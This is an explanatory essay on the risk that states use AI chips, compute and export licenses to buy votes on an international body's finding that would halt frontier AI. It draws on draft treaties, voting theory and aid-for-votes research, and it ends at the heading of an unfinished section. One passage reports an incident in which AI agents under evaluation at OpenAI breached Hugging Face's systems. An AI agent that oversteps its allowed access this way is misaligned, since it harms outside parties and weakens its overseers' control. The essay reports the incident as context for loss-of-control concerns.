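# AI chips, compute access and data-center investment as currency for international votes

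## Votes on AI capability and payments for votes

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published proposals for international agreements to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several include a body that would judge whether AI systems had become too dangerous to develop further and could order a stop if they had. A *capability finding* is an international body's formal decision on whether AI has crossed a defined level of ability. A *conditional halt* is an agreed stop to training the most advanced models that takes effect if the body finds that AI has crossed that level. States accept the halt before they know whether they will need it, and leave only the finding to be decided later.

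If states settle that question by voting, each vote is valuable to anyone who cares about the result. The United States and China would care a great deal, and they hold most of the world's AI chips, the specialized processors that advanced AI needs and that most other countries cannot make. Either government could offer a state chips, or data centers full of them, in exchange for its vote. No international body has the power to make a capability finding, so no government has ever bought a vote on one. The evidence about such trades therefore comes from draft treaties, chip deals made for other reasons, and vote buying in older institutions.

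### A draft treaty with a vote in it

The most useful example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated supplement on the If Anyone Builds It website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The drafters say they have no expertise in international law and offer the text as an illustration, but they specify who votes and how.

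The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency. All parties would sit in a conference, with one vote each. A 15-seat Executive Council would hold most of the power. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the conference would elect the other ten members by region for two-year terms. A technical secretariat under a Director-General would do the daily work of inspection and monitoring.

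Some limits would apply from the start, regardless of AI's capabilities. Parties could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps in a training run), and they would have to report any run above 10²². By 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times the 10²⁴ limit, according to *Summary* (2026), a short account of a related treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit.

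In addition to these limits, a conditional halt would let the agency pause a reported run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring of the run revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause would last until the agency judged that the runs could safely continue. The article does not define "worrisome" or specify which organ would order the pause. The role of votes is clearer in the related power to tighten the FLOP limits. The Director-General could do this immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. The Council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote, and a majority of the members present and voting would be enough to approve the change.

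A little arithmetic shows where a buyer would look. With all 15 members voting, eight votes are enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States, Britain and France want the tighter limit and that China and Russia do not. The supporters then need five of the ten elected members, and the opponents need six. But the Council also has a quorum of two thirds, or ten members. If China and Russia stayed away and persuaded four elected members to do the same, only nine would remain, the Council could not vote, and the emergency limit would lapse by itself. Blocking by absence therefore takes four states, where blocking by vote takes six. (The text does not forbid the Director-General to issue the same change again, which would blunt the tactic.)

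The Council's other decisions would also have major consequences. If it determined that a state had violated the treaty, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities.

### Designs that leave fewer votes to buy

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, MIRI's full version) keeps many of the same mechanisms but gives decisions to a council that starts with two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical staff. Selected other states may join the discussion but cannot vote, so no third state has a vote to sell. The draft does suggest rewarding states that join the agreement with access to AI infrastructure.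 It also allows the council to expand, which would give each new member a vote worth paying for.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, determine whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. If they find that it does, the participating states must ensure that its development pauses. States do not vote on the finding, so a government that wanted to change it would have to pressure another country's institute, which is possible but harder to arrange as a straightforward exchange.

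States may vote at the end of a halt as well as at the beginning. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a five-year agreement during which a new organization drafts the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot accept those conditions, they may extend the limits by two years or let them end. Finke expects companies with money at stake to try to satisfy any condition regardless of its intent, and others to spend resources on keeping the limits in place after they are no longer necessary. He also notes that a fixed expiry date gives everyone a specific time to pressure governments.

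### Why governments would dispute a finding

A vote is easier to buy when the voter could defend voting either way, and on AI capability the evidence would usually allow that. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluations, the tests that developers and governments run on models, as an immature science. Changing the prompts can shift a model's score considerably, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which a model might do harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, has stated that they cannot certify a system as safe.

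The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarize, says that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests with results that are hard to dispute, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon.

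Much also depends on who carries the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaties, want developers to show that it is safe. An ambiguous result would stop training only if developers carry the burden. A treaty's drafters could therefore settle most close cases before anyone voted, and I expect negotiators to fight over the burden-of-proof clause at least as hard as over the voting rule.

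Testing another country's model adds a problem of trust. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that both sides would need to be sure that the testers have the real model, that the process leaks no secrets, and that the tests are good enough. Special hardware may help with the first two but not with the quality of the tests, and they doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

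Timing is another problem, because a finding that waits for test results comes after the dangerous model already exists. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by capability than by FLOP, but no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so they use FLOP as a proxy. Finke also finds no definition of capability levels that would hold up against people trying to game it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific advisers on AI raised the general problem with governments in July 2026, saying that proof solid enough to justify action may arrive only after the time to act has passed.

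The stakes give governments strong reasons to exploit these doubts. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would cede the American lead in AI. Finke puts that lead over China at around seven months. A halt that froze both countries at their current levels would preserve the lead, while a ceiling that China could also reach would erase it. Armed forces that expect an advantage from the next generation of models would lose it, or their rivals would. Either government could therefore favor or fear the finding, depending on the terms.

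Smaller states would have less evidence to base their votes on. Many countries lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems independently, according to the UN advisers' report covered in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A council member in that position would rely on evidence from Washington, Beijing or the agency's own staff. Since it would have no strong view of its own to vote against, it would probably accept less in exchange for its vote.

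### What exists in late 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing to a body that could make a capability finding, but it is still far from one. The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, adopting the resolution without a vote. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel produces one annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", with thematic briefs as it sees fit. It works from existing research and cannot inspect a laboratory, order a test or bind a government.

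The panel has 40 members from 37 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for terms that end in February 2029. They serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. But Ukraine's delegate expressed "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). American officials objected to the whole arrangement and said that they would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, the Inquirer reported.

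The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027. Its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That rule would make it difficult to judge a new model quickly. The panel also called methods of evaluating AI "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic" in the report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

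In September the panel went about as far toward a capability finding as its mandate permits. Its first thematic brief examined an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that humans can reliably control such agents, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief did not require any government to act.

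The National reported that when the preliminary report came out in July, Guterres urged governments not to delay establishing common rules for AI. His appeal created no institution, and governments writing such rules would still have to settle whether an international body advises or decides. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. That conflict would be far greater for a panel that could trigger a halt than for one that writes reports.

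### Side payments, swing voters and threats

A *side payment* is a benefit that one state gives another in return for its vote, and that is separate from the matter being voted on. For example, if a council member supports a halt because a great power has agreed to let it import 50,000 AI chips, the chips are a side payment. Winning that member's support by exempting the medical AI it cares about from the treaty would be ordinary bargaining over the text.

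A *swing voter* is a state whose vote is not settled in advance and could change the result. A buyer has no need to pay a firm ally, which will vote its way anyway, and gains little from paying an undecided state if the count is already lopsided.

A government might pay for votes in favor of a finding because it fears advanced AI, or because it trails a rival and wants that rival to stop. It might pay for votes against one because its companies lead and expect to profit, or because it doubts that the other side would honor a halt. Buying votes against a finding has some advantages. The state that sells its vote can present a "no" as scientific caution, and in the 15-seat council an absence may have the same effect. A government that wants the finding to pass has to assemble a majority and is then bound by the halt itself.

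A payment also differs from a threat in that it leaves the voting state better off than if nobody had approached it, while a threat leaves the state worse off if it refuses. The sender has to deliver on a promise when it works, but has to carry out a threat only when it fails, and either can be a burden. Approving a chip sale that officials would otherwise have refused is a payment, and holding up one that they would otherwise have approved is a threat. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart, because they see only the approval or the delay, not what officials would have done without the vote.

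### Chips, compute, data centers and export licenses

AI chips are processors that do the huge numbers of parallel calculations AI models require. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that those 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² calculations (FLOP) and two years to perform 10²⁴. Developers of leading models therefore use thousands of chips at a time.

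*Compute* is the processing capacity that chips supply. Developers use it to train models, and they and their customers use it every time a model runs. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Excludable means that a supplier can withhold it, which is a large part of why it can serve as a reward. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 percent, and all other countries had the remaining 10 percent.

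A data center is a building that houses chips, along with the networking, power and cooling they need. A country without one can rent compute from a data center abroad, but it then depends on the owner and the owner's government. The fastest large data center that Finke cites took about four months to build, and the quickest plans for a site that draws a gigawatt of power allow twelve months. A state that sells its vote for a data center will therefore usually vote long before the building opens.

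States with little AI of their own need more than hardware. In every round of UN talks on AI, developing countries have pressed for *capacity-building*, the diplomatic term for training, equipment, models and technical help. According to the UN record of the meeting that founded the scientific panel, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, listed it among the bloc's core priorities.

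An export license is a government permit to sell a controlled product to a particular foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules for advanced AI chips. When a sale needs a license, BIS can approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or delay the decision. A private company owns the chips and the buyer pays for them, so a government that trades a license for a vote spends almost nothing from its own budget.

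## How access to chips can pay for a vote

*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three strategies for American AI exports: keeping chips within a small group of allies, selling them widely, and using them as leverage. Under the leverage strategy, American officials could ask a buyer to distance itself from the Chinese company Huawei, open its territory to American forces, or support American positions in UN votes in return for compute. Winter-Levy weighs the strategies without choosing one.

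Whether a state would accept chips in exchange for its vote depends on what it would give up by changing its vote and what it would lose by refusing. Even a very large chip deal can be a weak incentive, because the state might have obtained most of the deal's value without changing its vote.

### What the voting state compares

Take a council member that would rather vote against a capability finding, and a great power that wants it to vote in favor. (The reasoning is the same with the votes reversed.) Four quantities matter, each as the member's own government sees it:

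- *u* is what the state loses by voting against its own preference.
- *r* is the cost to its reputation.
- *S* is the surplus, meaning the value of the chip deal above the state's next best alternative.
- *q* is the chance that the deal depends on the vote.

The state switches its vote when *q* × *S* is greater than *u* + *r*.

*q* can be read as the difference between two probabilities. If officials think they have a 90 percent chance of getting the chips after voting as asked and a 65 percent chance after refusing, *q* is 0.25. Promises and threats both work by increasing *q*, so the formula covers both. *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008) likewise counts a threat to withhold aid as vote buying.

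The loss *u* depends partly on how close the vote is. A state that dislikes a halt suffers from its own "yes" only if that vote is decisive. If a halt would cost it $400 million and its vote has a one in ten chance of being decisive, the expected loss is $40 million. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) shows how a buyer can exploit this. In its simplest example, three members all dislike a proposal that needs two votes. Each member's dislike is a private number between 0 and 1. If the buyer pays only two members, both know that their votes are decisive, and the buyer has to offer each of them 1 to be sure of winning, for a total of 2. If the buyer pays all three, each expects the other two votes to be enough, so the buyer needs to offer only a little over 8/27 apiece, for a total of about 0.89.

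One theoretical result is that when a proposal needs *m* votes, the cheapest way to guarantee them is to pay at least 1.5*m* − 1 members, or everyone if the committee is smaller than that. On the 15-seat UN Security Council, where supporters needed five of the ten elected members, this implies paying at least seven. If members' dislike of the proposal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buying exactly five members would cost 5 units, while buying all ten would cost about 1.23. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a buyer who can reward decisive votes differently may capture a committee for almost nothing. The buyer promises a large sum to any member whose vote turns out to be decisive and a token sum to the rest. If everyone accepts, no single vote is decisive, so the buyer never owes the large sum.

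These results overstate how cheap it would be to buy votes on a real council, because they assume one buyer and here there would probably be two. Louis-Sidois and Musolff also assume that the buyer announces its offers, since a member accepts less for its vote only if it knows that others have sold theirs. But publicity raises *r*, which the state bears whether or not its vote was decisive. A buyer therefore can't get the low price while keeping its offers secret.

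The size of *r* is hard to estimate. Lockwood (2013), in *International Vote Buying*, finds that vote buying between states is legal and that no group of states has ever organized to oppose it. Eldar expects reputational costs to be weak, and to arise only when other governments learn of the deal. But Eldar distinguishes decisions in which members may pursue their own interests, such as those of the World Trade Organization, from decisions in which they owe a judgment to everyone. A capability finding is the second kind, so a government caught selling its vote on one would look worse than a government that had traded a tariff vote.

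In Eldar's analysis, vote buying does the most harm to such judgments when the buyer has strong selfish reasons and the seller has weak views or none. A council member that cannot test models itself is that kind of seller. But a payment can also improve a decision. If a state planned to reject a well-founded finding because its sovereign wealth fund owned shares in AI companies, paying it to vote "yes" would correct its vote.

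The surplus *S* depends on what the state could do without the deal. It could buy Chinese chips, though Winter-Levy judged in 2024 that China could not make enough advanced chips for itself and was unlikely to export many. But a state that wants to run models, not train them, may not need the best chips. It could also rent computing power from an American cloud service abroad, but it might prefer a data center at home, even a Chinese one. Waiting is also possible, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that new generations of chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Stockpiles therefore don't stay useful for long, and the supplier has new chips to offer every year or two.

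If Beijing makes its own offer for the opposite vote, the difference between the two expected payments has to cover *u* + *r*. The direction of the vote can also change *S*. A halt would end the training of the largest models and so reduce demand for chips, making them easier for everyone else to buy. A successful vote in favor of a finding would therefore lower the value of the chips promised for it, while a successful vote against would not.

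### What the paying government compares

A government that approves a chip sale takes on security risk and domestic opposition, but it gains export earnings and sometimes investment in return. These gains can outweigh the drawbacks, whereas cash aid is always a net cost to the government because the money leaves its budget.

Placing advanced chips abroad carries security risks. Winter-Levy reports the concern that a host government could steal the parameters of American models from a data center on its soil, or seize the building. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Members of Congress have objected to data centers in the United Arab Emirates for reasons like these.

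The gains can be larger. When the Trump administration approved chips for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in November 2025, the Saudi crown prince had just raised a pledge to invest in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). Governments often fall short of such pledges, and the chips were only one of many subjects under discussion. But if the chips caused just a thousandth of the $400 billion increase, that would be $400 million in investment. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approval as a core part of a broader "Compute Diplomacy". Egan adds that countries can swap software fairly easily but rarely replace a data center, so whoever builds first may keep the customer for decades.

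Chips can be a cheap payment for a vote because the exporting government may profit from the sale, but this also makes them a weak one. A government that profits from a sale wants to make it however the buyer votes, and the buyer knows that. Suppose the security risk and the opposition amount to $150 million, and the earnings and investment to $200 million. The exporting government gains $50 million, so the sale goes ahead anyway and the buyer gets nothing extra for its vote. If a higher risk instead creates a net cost of $60 million, and the vote is worth $100 million to the exporting government, it will approve the sale only in exchange for the vote. If the net cost is above $100 million, it will refuse in either case.

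A sale therefore depends on the vote only when its net cost is more than zero and less than the vote is worth. When a state estimates *q*, it is estimating the chance that its own deal falls in that range. Deals with rich, trusted buyers probably fall below it. The buyers most open to this kind of bargain are those whose applications officials could reasonably approve or reject.

Egan's case for selling widely makes the problem worse. If refusing a sale hands the customer to China for decades, the United States loses a great deal by refusing, so a threat to refuse is hard to believe. The Commerce Department also promised, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, continued support for exports to "allies and partners around the globe", which makes any hint that a particular partner might be left out less credible.

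A supplier can recover some leverage. When chips are scarce, as Belfield described them in 2024, it loses little by sending them to another buyer, so its threat to refuse is believable. It can supply the first 10,000 chips without conditions and bargain over the next 10,000, since the security risk grows with the size of the cluster. It can accept a loss by refusing one buyer so that the next ten take its threats seriously. It can also delay, which does less damage than refusal but can still strain relations. Winter-Levy records that Microsoft was dismayed by how long it took to license equipment for its partnership with the Emirati company G42. According to Emirati sources, Beijing used the wait as evidence that Washington was an unreliable partner.

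China was in roughly the opposite position in 2025. Egan reported that the country had not yet shown it could make competitive AI chips at scale. Any chip it sent abroad was one its own developers could not use, so supplying chips to other countries was a sacrifice, and a refusal to supply them was easy to believe.

### A worked example

In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Singh and Sanders, reporting for Reuters, put the value of 35,000 chips at an estimated $1 billion. These figures give a realistic quantity and price for a trade of chips for a vote, though nobody has reported any connection between this approval and a vote.

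Imagine that a supplier offers one such allotment to a council member. The buyer pays the full price, so the $1 billion is not a gift. Assume that the deal is worth 20 percent more to the state than its next best alternative, which makes *S* $200 million. Assume also that the state thinks there is a 0.25 chance that the deal depends on its vote. The expected payment is 0.25 × $200 million, or $50 million. Both assumptions are guesses, and the result moves a long way with them:

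| Surplus over the next best alternative | *q* = 0.05 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent ($50 million) | $2.5 million | $12.5 million | $37.5 million |
| 20 percent ($200 million) | $10 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| 50 percent ($500 million) | $25 million | $125 million | $375 million |

The largest payment is 150 times the smallest, for the same chips at the same price. If changing its vote would cost the state $100 million, then with a 20 percent surplus it would need to believe there was at least a 50 percent chance that the deal depended on the vote. With a 5 percent surplus, even certainty would not be enough. Better Chinese chips would therefore weaken the American offer even if no state bought them, because they would give states a better alternative and so reduce the surplus.

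For comparison, Lockwood reports that Russia offered Nauru $50 million in 2009 to recognize two breakaway provinces of Georgia, and that Iran paid the Solomon Islands $200,000 in 2008 for future UN votes against Israel. The middle cell of the table matches the Nauru offer, but neither Nauru nor the Solomon Islands could have done much with 35,000 AI chips. The surplus exists only for a state with the electricity, buildings and customers to use them. The security and reporting conditions that the Commerce Department attached to both approvals reduce it further.

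The effect on a government's vote also depends on who receives the surplus, because companies buy the chips. G42 and Humain have close ties to their states, so a benefit to either company is nearly a benefit to its government. When the buyer is an independent private firm, the government gets only taxes, jobs and perhaps some of the compute, so the benefit that could influence its vote is smaller.

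### Chips compared with other things to offer

A government paying for votes would want to offer something that is valuable to the voter, cheap to give, possible to withhold, divisible into larger and smaller amounts, revocable if the voter breaks its word, and deniable. The scores below are rough judgments from the paying government's point of view.

| | Valuable | Cheap to give | Possible to withhold | Divisible | Revocable | Deniable |
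|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High for the US, low for China | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Remote compute | Medium | High | High | High | High | High |
| Data-center investment | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| Training places | Low | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Open-weight models | Medium | High | None | None | None | Does not apply |

Chips lose points for revocability because a delivered chip keeps working, although the supplier can still withhold the next generation. Remote compute is easier to revoke because the supplier keeps control of the chips and can raise or lower access by the hour. This may make it seem the best payment, but it also reduces *S*, because a government that knows a supplier can cut it off will value the service less.

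Data-center investment is valuable, but it is hard to divide because a partly built data center is of little use, and a company cannot withdraw the investment once construction is under way. Training places are less valuable but easier to divide and withdraw. A government can offer twenty or two thousand of them in its universities and agencies at little expense, and such offers are routine enough to attract no attention. They would rarely change the vote of a state with a strong preference, but they might sway a state that had none.

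*Open-weight models* are AI models whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with enough compute can run them. A government cannot use them to win a vote, because states that vote against it can download them too. But they do affect its other offers. A free model makes compute more useful to a country with no AI developers of its own, and it can run on whichever chips the country manages to buy. A government could also selectively offer engineers to adapt the model to a local language.

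Deniability protects both sides from embarrassment, but it also makes the offer less clear. Angola was asking for American help during the Security Council's 2003 debate on Iraq. Lockwood quotes its UN ambassador as saying that no one was linking the two, "but it is all happening at the same time." If a payer leaves the link that vague, the state may conclude that the help would come anyway, which lowers *q*.

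A government buying votes can also use a less visible channel. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018) found in *Buying Votes and International Organizations* that Security Council members allied with the United States got more bilateral aid when they voted with it, while less friendly states got loans from the International Monetary Fund. The equivalent with compute would be to license chips directly to an ally, but to use a cloud contract or an international fund for a government that Congress dislikes.

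### Payments and rules

Supplier states could instead supply chips to every country that meets a published standard. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is the most detailed plan of this kind. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write safety standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Member states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. A country that failed could qualify later. Belfield models this rule on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which similarly restricts exports of nuclear material. The rule would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, and the only producers that would need to participate actively are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

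Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, could antagonize China, and might look like an unfair division between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, than be universal.

*Benefit sharing* is a broader idea. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines it as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI. Rich states could share compute and other resources, access to AI systems, or part of the profits. Some supporters want to reduce poverty, others want poorer countries to have a say in how AI develops, and governments with leading AI companies may want partners. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines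 redistribution with technology transfer, training, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contains a proposal for development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, and for coordinated international management of compute and chips.

Under a rule, a compliant state gets its chips however it votes, so *q* is zero, while under a payment its chips depend on the vote. In principle, one can tell them apart by asking whether the state's allocation would have been different if it had voted the other way.

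In practice the line is easy to cross, because someone has to decide which countries comply. If officials from the supplier states decide, or a council does by majority, a country that votes against them on a capability finding may be treated more harshly at its next inspection. So *q* can rise above zero without anyone breaking the rule. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would create this situation, because the same Executive Council would vote on both FLOP limits and violations.

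A supplier can also use chips to influence which states join a treaty or organization. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that membership of a joint AI project, with access to its technology, could be an incentive for states to accept stricter regulation. This would reward states for joining rather than for voting a certain way, but in a conference where each party has one vote, a supplier that uses chips to bring in ten friendly states changes the count without buying anyone's vote.

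A rule for chip access can also become a payment for a vote, depending on what it requires. Winter-Levy describes a narrower version of the leverage strategy, associated with the researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, that would use chips only to obtain safety measures, such as incident reporting and secure data centers. That version would rule out demanding support for a UN resolution about Taiwan, but demands about a capability finding are harder to exclude because the finding is itself a safety matter. Requiring a country to accept the agency's findings would be a reasonable condition for receiving chips, while requiring it to support a finding would be buying its vote, and an official could present one as the other.

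Shared profits can bias the council even when nobody makes a selective offer. If members receive a portion of AI companies' earnings, every member has a reason to vote against a finding that would lead to a halt and reduce those earnings. The drafters could reverse the bias by guaranteeing the payments during a halt.

Even the simplest benefit-sharing arrangements involve some exchange. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, which one can crudely view as payment for those resources. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to push weaker ones into adopting policies against their own interests. They note that people who want self-determination for poorer countries would see this as a defect, while governments with geopolitical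 aims might see it as an advantage.

A rule that leaves some discretion can still reduce vote buying, because it improves what a state gets if it doesn't sell its vote. Suppose the agreement guaranteed a compliant state 25,000 of the 35,000 chips in the worked example, however it voted. Only 10,000 would be left to bargain over, and the expected payment would fall from $50 million to about $14 million. This works only if the state believes the guarantee and the supplier governments give up most of the discretion that makes chips useful as leverage.

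## What aid and nuclear cooperation show about paying for votes

The worked example depended on two guesses, about how much more a chip deal is worth than the alternatives and how likely it is to depend on the vote. Nobody has measured either for chips. Economists have spent decades studying the exchange of foreign aid for votes, and in 2005 and 2006 India voted twice against Iran while it was waiting for American permission to buy nuclear technology. The aid studies have better numbers, while India's votes are closer to evidence that access to technology can win votes.

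### Aid to members of the Security Council

States that receive American aid tend to vote with the United States, but this doesn't prove that the aid bought their votes. As Carter and Stone (2010) point out, Washington may prefer to give money to governments that already agree with it. Researchers therefore look for situations in which a state's vote becomes more valuable while its opinions stay the same.

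*How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) uses American records from 1946 to 2001 to compare each developing country's aid during its time on the Council with its aid at other times, controlling for worldwide year-to-year changes in aid and for regional trends. The comparison relies on the rotation of seats. The ten elected members serve two-year terms and cannot stand again immediately. A state may campaign for years to get a seat, but it can't choose when to leave or know in advance whether its term will coincide with a war.

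American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 percent, or about $16 million a year in 1996 dollars, when it joined the UN Security Council. The increase depended heavily on world events. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Members received essentially no extra aid in the third of years with the fewest articles, while their aid rose by nearly 170 percent, or about $45 million, in the third with the most.

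The timing also fits payment for influence. Aid was normal in the year before a country was elected to its seat, rose in the election year, peaked in the second year of the term, and then fell back to roughly its earlier level. If the seat had merely drawn attention to the country's poverty, the extra aid should have outlasted the term.

The 59 percent estimate is widely cited, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. If membership had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate that large 5 to 10 percent of the time. The evidence for the result in busy years is stronger. The dollar amounts match the percentages applied to the sample's average of $26 million a year. A few very large recipients raise that average, so a typical small member probably gained less.

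None of this shows that any member changed its vote, as Kuziemko and Werker acknowledge. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money. Governments also tend to withdraw resolutions they expect to lose, as they did in 2003 with the resolution to authorize the invasion of Iraq. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, adds that most recorded Council votes are unanimous, so the aid may reward a member's prominence and have little to do with how it votes. In one well-known case of punishment, Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the first Gulf War.

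Dreher, Lang and colleagues got closer to the question in their study of bilateral aid and IMF loans, published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2022, because they analyzed the votes themselves. They found a link between extra bilateral aid and votes with the United States only among American allies. In a post on the journal's blog, *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies*, the researchers suggest that a government risks a scandal at home if voters learn that their taxes bought a hostile state's vote. The result is hard to reconcile with the theory that buyers don't waste money on firm allies. Either allied votes were less certain than they looked, or some of the money rewarded loyalty that Washington would have had anyway.

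### Which kinds of aid go with votes

Chips are a benefit in kind, supplied by one country's companies for a particular use. So it matters whether governments respond equally to all aid or mainly to money they can spend as they like.

In *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) expected flexible aid to be most effective at winning votes. They measured how often 143 countries voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly from 1973 to 2002. They separated program aid, such as general budget support, from project aid for things like roads and schools, grants from loans, and untied aid from tied aid, which the recipient must spend on the donor's goods. They cite an estimate that tying reduces the value of aid by 13 to 23 percent.

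Aid can influence votes, but votes can also attract aid, so the study used two methods to isolate the effect of aid on votes. The first used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which do not seem to reward votes, to predict how much American aid each country would have received based on need. The second used each country's own earlier aid and votes.

| Form of US aid | Prediction from other donors' aid | Method using earlier aid and votes |
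|---|---|---|
| Program aid | More votes with the US | More votes with the US |
| General budget support | More, but weak evidence | More |
| Project aid | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Loans | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Untied grants | More | More |
| Tied grants | No clear effect | More |

The overall pattern supports their expectation, but the result on tying is shaky. When they controlled for other influences on voting, such as income, debt and trade with the United States, the effect of untied grants disappeared in five of six versions of the analysis, while the effect of tied grants survived in five of six. The data on tying were also incomplete, so they treated aid as tied unless donors had reported it as untied. The study therefore gives little reason to think that requiring the chips to be American would stop a chip sale from influencing votes.

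The effects are also small. By the first method, extra program aid worth 1 percent of a country's GDP raised its agreement with the United States by about two percentage points, from an average of 22 percent. For a country with a GDP of $20 billion, that is $200 million a year for agreement on about two more votes in every hundred. The effects of budget support and untied grants were more than twice as large on the votes that the State Department classed as important. These figures describe a shift in overall voting across a year of mostly routine resolutions, and they can't be converted into a price for one decisive vote.

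Other researchers have disagreed about whether aid affects votes. Dreher and colleagues list five earlier studies that found an effect and three that found none. According to *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General Assembly* (2020), Alker found as early as 1964 that American aid affected votes on some subjects, including the admission of Communist China. Dreher and colleagues also ran their tests on the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies and found no comparable pattern. Even a reliable American result would therefore be weak evidence about whether Chinese offers work.

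Among these categories, a chip deal looks most like project aid, which had no clear effect. But a country that loses one donor's road project can often find another donor or pay for the road itself, while a buyer denied an export license can't get the same chips by spending more. The finding on project aid therefore probably understates how much access to chips could influence the votes of a country with few other suppliers. It fits better where a Chinese substitute is good enough.

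### The Whaling Commission

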